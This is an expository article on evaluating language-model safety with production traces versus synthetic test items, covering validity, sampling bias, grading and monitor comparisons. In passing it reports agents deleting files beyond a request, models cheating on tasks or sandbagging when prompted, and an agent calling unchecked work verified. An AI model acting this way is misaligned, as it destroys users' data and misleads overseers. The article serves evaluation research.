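# Production Traces and Synthetic Examples in the Safety Evaluation of Language Models

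## The examples being compared and the terms for judging them

A safety benchmark for a language model is a set of test items and a rule for scoring what the model does with them. An item might be a request for help with a crime, a document with a malicious instruction hidden in it, or a computer task that requires care to do correctly. Developers run these benchmarks before releasing a model and use the scores to argue that it is safe enough, or safer than the last one.

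Few of the items in language-model benchmarks come from real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Of these, 43.3% included new items that their creators wrote by hand, and 31.2% included items generated by a language model (many benchmarks mix their sources). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A synthetic example is an item that a person writes or a model generates for testing. A production trace is the record of a deployed model's real use: the conversation, the model's outputs, and any tool calls (instructions the model sends to other software, such as a command to read a file) with their results. Some evaluators now use production traces in place of synthetic examples, often in the same format and with the same labels. Even when the format stays the same, a score may mean something different,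 and the evaluator may be able to see a different set of failures.

### One task, written twice

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. Suppose a developer asks one to clear out old log files. Both records below are invented, and they share a schema, which is the fixed set of fields and labels that every item in a benchmark has.

| Field | Synthetic item | Production trace |
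|---|---|---|
| Context | One user message: delete the log files in the folder `logs` that are older than 30 days, and leave everything else alone. | Eight user messages about a failing build, then a ninth: the disk is full, can the agent clear out the old logs? The developer names no folder and no age. |
| Tool calls | One listing of the folder, then one command that deletes the whole folder. | About 70 calls before the request. After it, several disk checks, a listing, and a command that deletes every `.log` file untouched for 14 days, in all subfolders. |
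| Tool results | The listing shows six old logs, two recent ones and a customer database. The deletion succeeds. | The listing breaks off after 200 lines. The deletion returns no message. |
| Output | "I removed the old logs." | "I freed 31 GB by removing old logs." |
| Indicators | The delete command covers more than the request allowed. | The command is broad, the agent asked nothing first, and the developer's next message is "wait, where are the March runs?" |
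| Side effects | Loss of the database and of two recent logs. | Perhaps the loss of experiment records that happened to end in `.log`. The trace holds no information about backups. |
| Verdict | Unsafe. The author built the violation in. | Probably unsafe. A grader has to infer it. |

Published benchmarks use similar schemas. *HINTBench* (2026), which covers harmless requests that end in harm without any attacker, represents a trace as a sequence of states, actions and observations, (s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T, a_T, o_T). An auditor predicts a verdict y, which is 1 for an unsafe trace and 0 for a safe one, and a set of pairs (t, c), where t is a risky step and c is the type of risk. For the synthetic log item, y is 1 and the set contains one pair, (2, destructive operation). For the production trace, the auditor must first decide whether the set is empty.

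The length of the invented trace is within the range of real ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. These sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. Long sessions raise those averages. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of the same collection, and found a median of 3 user messages for Cursor and 5 for Claude Code, two popular agents. But Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, found that in the longest sessions, the time the agent works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

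The accident is plausible. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether that meant certain cells or whole rows. The model chose whole rows and offered no backup, and the user later reported that all the data was gone. The case comes from OpenAI's private conversations, so outsiders have only her paraphrase. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reported that three developers complained publicly in July 2026 that a coding model had deleted files or live data beyond the work they had assigned. Those are allegations, and one of the three said the damage began after the agent had finished the task.

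The verdict on a production trace is hard to infer. Tang and colleagues had a language model search their sessions for episodes in which the agent had gone against what the developer said or meant. It flagged 29,896, and a second pass that checked each claim against the quoted evidence kept 16,118, or 53.9%. Many of the rejected claims probably had one of two faults that the researchers had noticed in a manual check. In some, the model had applied its own idea of good conduct although the developer had shown no displeasure, and in others it had blamed the agent based on files or tool results that were not in the log. A grader could easily make the second mistake on the March runs by assuming there was no backup and calling the episode a disaster. Even on the episodes that were kept, two human experts gave the damage the same severity rating only 71% of the time, and the model matched their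 agreed rating 64% of the time.

Tang and colleagues count an episode only when the developer pushes back in the conversation. They therefore also miss episodes where the developer says nothing, and a second pass can't recover them. If the developer in the example had restored the March runs from a backup without mentioning it, the trace would have been recorded as clean.

Labels that an author builds in can also be wrong. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynAE*, a framework for checking synthetic agent data, that generated items may contain tools that do not exist, or outputs that look plausible but do not follow the instruction. If the model that generated the log item had placed the customer database in another folder, the label "unsafe" would rest on a loss that never occurred. An author can check for that error by reading one short item, but no one can learn about the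 developer's backups from the trace, however carefully they read it.

### Three replacements that share a name

"Using production data" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to quote a result from one as if it came from another.

An evaluator can keep the context of the trace and discard the old model's response to it. The part of a conversation before the response under test is called the prefix. In the example, it includes everything up to and including the ninth message, with the agent's earlier replies and tool calls. The evaluator gives this prefix to the candidate model, which is the unreleased model under evaluation, and has it write its own response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this on a large scale at OpenAI and call it deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Replaying prefixes tests what a new model would do in situations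 that real users create, including vague requests. The drawback is that nobody reacts to the candidate's response. In the log example, the developer's startled question about the March runs came after the old model's deletion, so it isn't in the prefix, and a grader has to judge the new command without the clue that revealed the problem with the old one. Such a clue was decisive in the Excel case, where, by Sheahan's account, the wrong assumption became apparent only after the user had run the code.

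The evaluator can also keep the old model's response and give the whole trace to a grader or a monitor as a test item. A grader is a model or person that labels whether an output shows a given failure, and a monitor is an automated system that watches an agent's work for signs of trouble. Each item in *ATBench* (2026) is a completed trace with a single safe-or-unsafe verdict. According to its documentation, the benchmark evaluates graders and guard models, not the rate at which agents misbehave in deployment. For such tests, it is useful to distinguish natural outputs, which a model produced in ordinary use without any instruction to display the behaviour under study, from elicited outputs, which someone obtained by instructing or provoking the model to display that behaviour. If a monitor catches the broad delete command in a natural trace, the result is evidence of the monitor's ability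 to detect such commands, but it leaves open how often the next model will issue them.

The remaining option is to replace simulated surroundings with real ones. Many agent tests use simulated tools. In ToolEmu, one of several synthetic resources that *AgentDrift* (2026) lists, a language model stands in for the tools and makes up their results, so an agent can take risky actions without consequences. An evaluator could instead give the agent a real file system in a disposable container, or a real developer to work with. A test needs these real surroundings to establish whether the files are gone, whether a backup restores them and whether the developer notices. The request can still be wholly synthetic. An unreleased model cannot be tested with full realism because, as Williams and colleagues observe, letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

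These choices can be combined in any way. An evaluation could replay the real prefix with simulated tools, or run the one-line synthetic request on a real disk. It is therefore useful to ask which part of a "realistic" evaluation was real. The word "real" can also mean different things. Wang and colleagues compare synthetic datasets with "real" ones, but the real data in their experiments are three public benchmarks.

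A set of real examples may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations already draw on production traffic. One such set consists of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, so it is deliberately skewed even though every prompt is real. A benchmark of log-clearing requests that all ended in lost data would be skewed in the same way.

### From a sign in a trace to a claim about a model

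Nobody can directly observe an agent's respect for the limits of its permission. In measurement theory, such a quantity is a construct, and the observable variables that stand in for it are indicators. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies these terms to whole benchmarks, where a model's capability is the construct and its test scores are the indicators. In a single trace, an indicator is an observable sign from which a grader or monitor infers a failure, such as the over-broad path in the delete command or the developer's "wait". An indicator can mislead, since a broad command is harmless if the folder holds only logs, and a developer may say "wait" for reasons unrelated to any failure.

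A side effect is a consequence outside the requested task, whether for files, systems, the user or other people. The 31 GB of free space is the requested result. The loss of the database in the synthetic item is a side effect, and the loss of the March runs may be one, depending on what the developer meant by "old logs". An indicator and a side effect can each occur without the other. An agent can run a reckless command and destroy nothing, or lose something valuable with a command that looks routine.

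Prevalence is the share of responses in a given body of traffic that show a given failure, so it depends on which traffic is counted. Suppose that one response in 1,000 in a company's coding traffic deletes files and that 2% of those deletions go beyond the request. The prevalence of overreaching deletion is then 2 in 100,000 among all responses and 2 in 100 among deletions, and both figures are correct. If the same model fails 30 of 200 synthetic log items, that 15% failure rate depends on how tempting the test's writers made the wrong command, so it is not a prevalence.

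How informative the 15% is depends on its construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. The synthetic log item's validity is open to doubt because its user explicitly says to leave everything else alone. A model may pass by following that instruction and still lack the judgement about unstated limits that the production trace requires. Psychologists have two standard checks. For convergent validity, scores on tests of the same construct should rise and fall together, so a model that is careful with logs should also be careful with, say, old database tables. For discriminant validity, those scores should track each other more closely than they track scores on unrelated tests. If carefulness with logs correlates just as strongly with history trivia scores as with carefulness with tables,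 the item is measuring general ability.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome, such as the rate of overreaching deletions once the model is in use. An evaluator can establish it only after release, by running the same grader on the model's traffic. Neither kind of validity guarantees the other. The synthetic items might rank models correctly by carefulness yet fail to predict the rate of overreaching deletions after release, because real developers seldom phrase requests the way these items do. A crude count of recursive delete commands might forecast complaints fairly well without measuring respect for limits. Another property, ecological validity, is the degree to which test conditions represent the conditions of real use, and it is often what people mean when they praise a test as realistic.

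### Why developers write synthetic items at all

The scientific reason for using synthetic examples is control. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examines how an email-screening agent's standing instructions affect its security. It tested 11 models on the same 2,000 synthetic emails under 10 different sets of instructions, for 220,000 judgements in all. Because the emails stayed the same, they could not account for differences in results between the sets. An author can likewise test the log item with and without the words "leave everything else alone" and compare the results. Production traces don't allow this comparison because no two of them differ by only one sentence.

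Known labels reduce grading work as well as errors. The author of the synthetic item knows which file was off limits, so a short script can check whether it still exists. The production trace needs graders and people to check them. This advantage shrinks where nobody can tell a good synthetic example from a bad one. *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (hamel.dev, 2025), a practitioner's guide, warns against relying on generated data for legal filings, medical records and languages with little training text, among other cases.

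Production traces also raise privacy concerns, since a trace of a developer's work may include customer names, passwords and unreleased code. Wang and colleagues write that firms test agents on synthetic traces in part because real traces can contain sensitive data and are scarce, especially before deployment, when a new product has no users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that AI companies usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers. A synthetic benchmark can be made public for anyone to rerun, but readers have to trust a company's scores on traces it keeps private. Much of the evidence in this field comes from a single company, OpenAI.

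The last reason, and the hardest to dispute, is that some failures have not happened yet or have not been caught. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted labelled transcripts of agents misbehaving during tests. Among its existing runs, which came from test tasks rather than production, it found 103 in which a model had cheated unprompted by getting round the constraints of its task. It also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found none, so it instructed models to sandbag and included 1,505 of these prompted runs in the dataset. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, and METR had another model edit those remarks out. METR warns that the prompted examples may be unrealistic and are often obvious, and that an agent sandbagging unprompted might be much subtler.

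## What ecological validity means and how it is assessed

Ecological validity, as the psychologist Egon Brunswik originally used the term, is the correlation between a cue that an organism can perceive and a fact that it has to infer. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) illustrates the idea with a judge who decides on bail. The judge can't observe whether a defendant will abscond and has to rely on cues such as the defendant's age, offence and ties to the community. The ecological validity of each cue is its correlation with absconding across the cases in that judge's environment.

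The same calculation works for deleted log files. Suppose a company has 1,000 traces in which an agent deleted something, and the agent went too far in 20 of them. The developer's next message contains "wait" after 12 of those 20 deletions and after 49 of the other 980. The word is 12 times as common after an overreach, but its correlation with overreach is only 0.32 because most messages containing it follow harmless deletions. In Brunswik's sense, 0.32 is the ecological validity of "wait", which measures how well the word indicates overreach and not how realistic a test is.

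Brunswik had a separate idea for realistic tests, which he called representative design. Its basic rule, according to Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998), is that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they followed this rule for people but ignored it for situations. Hammond's example is research on how accurately people judge the character of others, in which 50 to several hundred participants often judged the same person. A safety evaluator makes the same mistake by running one scenario 1,000 times and reporting the result as the model's failure rate. The evaluator knows the rate for that scenario precisely but has sampled only one of the situations the model will encounter.

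Brunswik's attempt at sampling situations resembles drawing production traces at random. As Dhami and colleagues describe it, an experimenter accompanied a student through her daily routine over four weeks. At random intervals, he asked her to stop and estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, until he had 180 situations.

The usual alternative was systematic design, in which the experimenter varies a few factors and holds the rest constant. Brunswik objected that this separates factors that occur together in nature and creates combinations that never occur. He wanted stimuli to match a defined population in their values and distributions, in the correlations between them, and in the validity of each cue. In ordinary use, for example, a folder called `logs` probably contains only logs, so its name is a good cue that the contents are expendable. If a benchmark author hides a customer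 database in half of such folders, the name no longer predicts whether the contents are expendable. The benchmark may then penalize agents for relying on a cue that is usually reliable, and pass agents whose suspicion would get in the way of ordinary work.

### "Real-world" as a standard

The term later took on the meaning of Brunswik's other idea. Hammond traces the change to the early 1970s, when someone (he isn't sure who) began to use "ecological validity" to mean that results would hold outside the laboratory. He considers this a corruption of both concepts. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with the newer sense and defends both senses, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. A 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) similarly holds that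 ideas evolve and that a change of meaning is not in itself a problem.

The more serious objection concerns vagueness. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, quote Hammond's remark that there is "no such thing as a 'real-world'", since nobody has given it any properties. They also find that researchers who rank experiments from artificial to natural, or from simple to complex, seldom explain how they placed an experiment on the scale. The dispute goes back at least to the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open with a latch. Wesley Mills complained that cats in small enclosures would not behave naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying any concrete fault in them.

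Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the specific context they study, such as attention while baking a cake with a partner or sitting in a waiting room, instead of writing about "real-world attention". Developers could do the same. An evaluator can sample "deletion requests that paying users make to a coding agent in long sessions", but "real-world coding" is too vague to sample. Using "ecological validity" in its newer sense does no harm once the target is named.

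Work on AI benchmarks has kept this loose wording. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes ecological validity one of three design goals for a test of data-analysis agents and defines it as being "representative of the real world". It assesses this more narrowly, by asking domain experts whether the tasks and data resemble those of real companies, but it does not name any company, industry or period whose data the benchmark is supposed to represent.

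### From real data to a valid result

It is tempting to argue that a test built from production traces is valid because its data are real. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The items come from real use.
2. The sample represents the use that the evaluator wants to predict.
3. Each item keeps the context that shaped the behaviour.
4. The grader measures the property that the evaluator cares about.

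If all four hold and the sample is large enough, the failure rate in the test should be close to the failure rate in use. Some simple algebra shows what the premises contribute. Divide the traffic to be predicted into kinds of task. Let w_k be the share of kind k in that traffic, and p_k the rate at which the candidate model really fails on it. The true prevalence is then P = Σ w_k p_k. The test has its own shares v_k and its own measured failure rates q_k, so its score is T = Σ v_k q_k. The error is

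T − P = Σ (v_k − w_k) q_k + Σ w_k (q_k − p_k).

The first sum is the error from having the wrong mix of tasks, and it is zero if the sample is representative. The second is the error within each kind of task, which arises when items lose their context, when the grader is wrong, or when a model recognises the test and behaves differently. The equation has no term for the origin of the items, which matters only as a reason to expect both sums to be small, and that expectation can be wrong for several reasons.

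Even a test made entirely of real traffic can give the wrong failure rate if the traffic is old. Suppose that 90% of last year's requests to a coding agent were short edits, on which the candidate fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% were long tasks, on which it fails 2% of the time. A test on that traffic gives a failure rate of 0.29%. If long tasks now make up 40% of requests, the true rate is 0.86%, about three times as high. An evaluator who knows the new mix can correct this by giving long tasks more weight, but reweighting can't account for kinds of task that did not exist last year, such as requests that involve a newly connected email account. The release itself may also change the mix, because users give longer tasks to a more capable agent. Traffic can go out of date quickly. By Anthropic's figures, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code nearly doubled in three months.

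Filtering by consent also distorts the mix of traffic, in a way that is harder to detect. Let c be the share of traffic from users who allow its use, and let p_c and p_n be the failure rates for users who consent and users who don't. A test on consented traffic underestimates the true rate by (1 − c)(p_n − p_c). If 20% of traffic has consent and the two rates are 1% and 3%, the test gives 1% when the true rate is 2.6%. Collecting more consented traces makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Weighting by language or type of task helps if, within each category, the model fails equally often for both groups, but consented traces alone can't show whether it does. There is reason to doubt it for coding agents, since the SWE-chat sessions come from open-source developers who agreed to share them, and people who work on confidential code for a bank probably have different files,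 rules and habits.

A trace can also be recent and typical but incomplete. Suppose that a privacy filter removes all tool results from the log-clearing trace but keeps the messages. The candidate model then has to respond without the folder listing that the original agent saw. It may guess, or it may request a new listing when there is no file system to provide one. Either way, the evaluator is measuring how the model behaves when it lacks information. The error could go in either direction, since missing results might make one model cautious and another reckless. The grader also can't tell whether the deleted files were logs. The same filter would do no harm if the trace were about a grammar question. An evaluator can test how much this loss matters by removing the tool results from traces that still have them and comparing the model's responses before and after.

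An item can fail the premise about origin completely and still be what neuropsychologists call ecologically valid. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, gives the field's common definition, under which a test has ecological validity if performance on it predicts behaviour in everyday settings. Suppose a person writes a task with a folder called `foo`, nine files called `a1` to `a9`, and an instruction to delete the odd-numbered ones. Nobody would mistake it for a developer's request. But if, over a dozen releases, the models that deleted too much in `foo` were also the ones that overreached most in production, the item would meet this definition. It would be a useful warning sign, and a script could grade it. Resemblance to everyday demands is called verisimilitude, and assessors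 establish it by judgement.

The four premises are therefore one way to reach a valid result, and a track record of prediction is another. According to Dhami and colleagues, Brunswik's method of representative design can also include artificial stimuli, provided they preserve the properties of the environment. A track record may not last, though, because the `foo` item could stop being predictive once developers train models on tasks like it.

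### Five ways of checking

Evaluators have several ways to support a claim of ecological validity, and the claims they can support differ.

| Method | What a good result supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking provenance: who produced each item, when, and what someone later removed | The items are genuine and come from a known group and period | The mix of tasks, the missing context and the grading |
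| Comparing distributions: session length, topic, missing fields and so on | The test matches the target on the quantities compared | Other quantities, and the way the quantities combine |
| Blinded judgements: a judge sees a real and a generated item and picks out the generated one | Single items carry few visible signs of their origin | The mix of items |
| Agreement in behaviour: the same models take the synthetic and the real test | The synthetic test can replace the real one for those models and failures | Results for a new kind of model, or a fault that both tests share |
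| Forecasts checked after release | The whole procedure worked for that model, failure and period | The next model, or a grader error that affects both forecast and outcome |

*Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to compare distributions well. It describes work at Oracle on a benchmark of synthetic clinical records for agents that look for gaps in care, such as an overdue blood test. Software generated the patients, staff acting as clinicians put them through demonstration workflows, and the same pipeline that handles real clients' data processed the records. The resulting records were very sparse, so the researchers used fixed rules to fill in some missing outcomes, dates and supporting facts, and to rewrite the descriptions of medical measures so that fewer followed the same template.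 They also built a deliberately unrealistic control, which filled many gaps but left the templates unchanged. For comparison, they had summary statistics from one real group of patients.

| Percentage of | Original | Revised | Unrealistic control | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing | 79.44 | 72.19 | 59.40 | 67.01 |
| Rows with enough information to act on | 12.75 | 20.10 | 33.36 | 29.94 |
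| Patients with no such row | 38.94 | 3.11 | 0.04 | 30.45 |
| Descriptions starting with one of the three commonest openings | 100.00 | 55.56 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The revision scored better on the researchers' own measures of realism, but its summary distance from the real patients rose from 9.70 to 30.69. The table shows that it moved the first two quantities towards the real figures but almost eliminated patients with nothing to act on, who make up 30% of the real group. It also varied the wording of descriptions, which had been as uniform as those in the real data. Bazgir and colleagues see no contradiction, because they treat internal realism and closeness to a source as separate goals. But closeness to real records is the goal that matters for predicting how an agent will perform on them, and Hammond warned about using "realism" as a standard without naming its target. The real group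 is a limited reference, however, because it is a single cohort that the researchers used only in aggregate.

Real records are also messier than writers of synthetic records tend to expect. In the real cohort, race was unknown for 64.73% of records and language for 63.53%, while the synthetic records were much cleaner. Filling in those fields would improve the benchmark's appearance but make it less representative of the cohort.

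A synthetic set can match every row of such a table and still get the combinations wrong. Suppose that 20% of coding sessions are long, that 10% of requests are vague, and that four in five vague requests come in long sessions. Then 8% of requests are both vague and part of a long session. In a synthetic set that matches the two percentages but pairs them at random, only 2% are. If overreach happens mostly when a vague request comes late in a long session, the synthetic set will miss most of the cases that matter. Bazgir and colleagues recommend measuring such conditional patterns, for example the ages of patients whose records contain enough information to act on.

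The clinical study also shows that similar scores on synthetic and real data are weak evidence when nearly everything passes, because agreement is then almost guaranteed. All the synthetic versions met the benchmark's minimum score of 0.90 for one of the agent's tasks, and the unrealistic control scored 0.9167. In the agent's other task, explaining gaps in care, all 123 outputs graded on the real cohort passed the general safety check, and scores on the synthetic versions were also close to the maximum. A check on whether the agent handled dates and timing properly was more informative, since the average was 0.61 on the real cohort and varied widely between the synthetic versions. But each synthetic version had only 21 to 23 outputs, and the evaluation of the real cohort used a different setup, so the study can't show which version best reproduces the agent's behaviour on real records.

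### What a blinded test can establish

AvalancheBench uses blinded judgements to test whether its generated text looks natural. Its three tasks concern an invented clothing brand, travel agency and software company, and a program generates the data for each from a specification of hidden facts, such as which customers like which product. Kłeczek and colleagues pair sampled items with items that people created, randomise the order, and ask a domain expert which item in each pair is synthetic. They revise the generator and repeat the comparison until the experts' accuracy is close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

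How much this establishes depends first on the number of pairs. An expert who gets 10 out of 20 right has scored 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%, so the expert could still have considerable skill. With 200 right out of 400, the interval narrows to roughly 45% to 55%. The main text of the AvalancheBench paper gives neither the number of pairs nor the experts' success rate. Repeating the test until the generator passes also makes it more likely to pass by luck. If an expert can really spot 70% of generated items, and the process ends when the expert gets 11 or fewer out of 20 right, the generator would pass any one round by luck 11% of the time. Over five rounds without any real improvement, it would have a 45% chance of passing at least once. Setting aside new pairs for one final test would remove that problem.

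A larger sample still could not establish that the benchmark is representative, because a blinded test examines items one pair at a time and representativeness is a property of the whole collection. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 genuine support tickets, all about the same forgotten-password problem, and each is paired with another genuine ticket. A judge asked to pick the fake in each pair can only guess, because both tickets are genuine. The benchmark would pass the test even though it covers very little of the company's support work.

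In AvalancheBench, half of the product reviews are generic remarks such as "works as expected", and 16% of the support tickets point to the wrong document. An expert may find each review and ticket entirely natural without knowing whether these proportions are typical of any real company, so asking experts whether individual items look natural cannot validate the proportions. Kłeczek and colleagues did not ask their experts to validate the distributions, because an ideal system should solve the task whatever the distributions are.

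That reasoning holds for an agent that never fails. The best combination of model and agent software in their experiments averaged 0.82 out of 1. When an agent is imperfect, the mix of tasks changes its score and sometimes its ranking. The overall winner came fourth of five on the customer-support task, so a company that mainly needs support analysis would choose a different system.

Failing a blinded test is equally ambiguous, because experts might recognise generated tickets by their tidy punctuation, which may have no effect on what an agent does with them. A language model acting as judge, as in OpenAI's comparison of simulated and real agent sessions, may detect signs of origin that people overlook. In either case, the evaluator needs to know which feature revealed the item's origin and whether changing it alters the behaviour of the model under test.

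Checking a forecast against what happens after release avoids many of these questions because it tests the conclusion directly. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have made such comparisons. But a forecast and an observed rate can agree because both measurements share a fault. If a grader misses half of all overreaching deletions, both in the test and in the traffic after release, a forecast of 2 per 10,000 will match an observed rate of 2 per 10,000 even though the true rate is 4 per 10,000. An evaluator can catch this by having people review a random sample of the responses that the grader passed, although a failure this rare would require a very large sample.

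## Replacing synthetic examples while keeping the schema

An evaluator who doubts a synthetic benchmark can check it before release by giving the same models a version built from production traces. A shared schema lets the same software score both versions. If the score falls by 20 points, the evaluator can conclude that the synthetic items overstated safety by 20 points only if nothing but the source of the items changed, and usually much else changes too.

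### What can change inside a fixed schema

A schema specifies an item's fields, the label names and the scoring rule, but not the contents of the fields. The two invented log-clearing records have the same fields but differ in length, ambiguity and missing context.

The mix of failures can change too. Suppose that in most unsafe synthetic items the agent deletes a whole folder, while in most unsafe production traces it deletes a few files too many. Both kinds of failure are labeled "unsafe", but the production failures are mostly subtler. Synthetic items also reflect patterns in how the generating model writes. If that model always lists the valuable file last, a monitor may learn to check the last file. These differences affect how difficult the evaluation is, but no field in the schema records them.

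Labels also differ in certainty, but most schemas use the same word for a verdict that an author built into an example and one that a grader inferred. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post about 8,600 real coding sessions, describes a schema that records uncertainty. A language model grader records whether a behaviour is present, whether it is severe, and whether the verdict is a "tough call", meaning that repeated judgements would split about evenly. In one example, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page behind the login. The agent had written the link into the layout and the site had deployed successfully, so it could fairly infer that the link worked, but it had not verified this. The rubric counts the claim as overselling and marks it as a tough call. An evaluator can use this field to check whether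 a fall in score comes mainly from the doubtful labels.

### Designing a controlled comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether synthetic traces of file deletions give a misleading picture of three monitors. The evaluator tries to change the source of the traces and as little else as possible.

The evaluator starts with the production traces, since an author can write synthetic traces to fit them but not the reverse. For each one, the evaluator notes the task (clearing logs, dropping old database tables) and the type of failure (folder too broad, wrong age limit, none). An author or a model then writes a synthetic trace from that note without seeing the original, so that it doesn't become a template. It is better to match only on task and failure type at first and measure the gap between production and synthetic results. If production requests are harder because they are vaguer,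 matching on vagueness at this stage would remove the difference that the evaluator wants to measure. After measuring the gap, the evaluator can match on further properties, such as length and ambiguity, one at a time to see which of them explains it.

Matching is harder when a live person replaces a simulated user. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes this problem with τ²-bench, a benchmark whose tasks are written for a simulated customer. A task may instruct the simulator to be mysterious and reveal little, and its text includes the intended solution. People given that text would have acted out a prescribed mood and known the answer in advance. The researchers therefore rewrote the tasks, keeping every objective and constraint but letting participants use their own words and react in their own way.

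Each source must contribute the same ratio of safe to unsafe traces. If all the unsafe traces were synthetic and all the safe ones came from production, a monitor that had only learned to recognise generated text would score 100%. This mistake is easy to make with existing datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers of malicious prompts, lists several datasets that contain only malicious items, including AdvBench with 520 and HarmBench with 400. It warns that a classifier trained on such datasets can learn to identify which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether the prompt is malicious.

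Graders should label all the traces in one shuffled sequence without knowing their source. Any clean-up has to apply to both sources, or graders could use it to tell them apart. In METR's *MALT* (2025), the dataset of labelled agent transcripts, for example, the model that edited the reasoning in the prompted runs also processed the reasoning in all the others. After labelling, the evaluator can ask the graders to guess each trace's source. If they guess well, their labels may partly reflect what they expect of real and generated traces.

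Every monitor then labels every trace from both sources. The figures below are invented.

| Unsafe traces caught (%) | Synthetic | Production | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95 | 70 | −25 |
| Monitor B | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Monitor C | 80 | 61 | −19 |

The average catch rate fell by 18 points. If every monitor had fallen by 18, the synthetic traces would have been too easy, but evaluators could still have used them to pick the best monitor. However, monitor A, which had led B by 5 points, fell 15 points further than B, so B now leads by 10. Reporting only the average would hide this change in ranking, which matters more than the average to a company choosing a monitor.

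Small leads can also reverse by chance. With 100 unsafe traces from each source, a catch rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The evaluator can resample the traces many times and report how often each ranking recurs. Resampling all of a developer's traces together is safer than resampling single traces, because traces from one developer reflect the same files and habits.

Grader agreement should be reported separately, since a lower score may reflect less reliable labels rather than worse monitors. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement between two graders and p_e is the agreement expected if they labelled independently at their usual rates. If each grader calls half of the traces unsafe, p_e is 0.5, and 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84. If each calls only 5% unsafe, p_e is 0.905, and the same 92% gives a kappa of 0.16.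 Kappas from the two sources are comparable only if both have a similar mix of labels. The equal mix makes the comparison fair but differs from ordinary traffic, where failures are rare and a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false.

### Valid test items can be too easy

None of the studies discussed here replaces a safety benchmark's synthetic items with production outputs while holding all else fixed. The closest studies concern reading comprehension, research methods and customer service, and each leaves out part of this design.

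Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests understanding of negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. After many rounds of prompt revision, the model wrote new questions and edits to the passages under the original guidelines. One author judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and human-written material side by side, and rated the generated version valid more often in four of six categories.

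To compare scores, Gill and colleagues kept only generated items that an author had judged valid and for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. They tested five models on both versions. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and overlap with the correct answer, scored from 0 to 100, for DROP.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
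|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every model gained between 17 and 24 points and the ranking did not change. On CondaQA the gains were smaller, but six of the ten pairs of models reversed order, and GPT-4o went from last to first. The size of a score change is therefore not a reliable guide to how much the ranking changes.

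The CondaQA reversal deserves some caution. On a stricter measure, which requires correct answers to the same question about four versions of a passage, Llama fell from first place (51.2%) to last (36.4%). Those percentages fit samples of 43 and 44 sets of passages, a difference of six sets. A difference that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Filtering for agreement may also have left the easier generated questions. The result shows that a validity check cannot replace a difficulty check, but not that production data would be harder than generated data, because people wrote the original items specifically to be hard for models.

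*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research method descriptions, comes closer to replacing synthetic items with real ones. It contains 163 gaps that had obstructed people trying to reproduce published work, such as an unstated step in a procedure. It also has 497 synthetic counterparts, each made by removing or altering one detail in a complete description. Both kinds of item have the same fields and labels. A model has to decide whether a description is complete enough to implement, find the gap, and propose a question or a search that would fill it.

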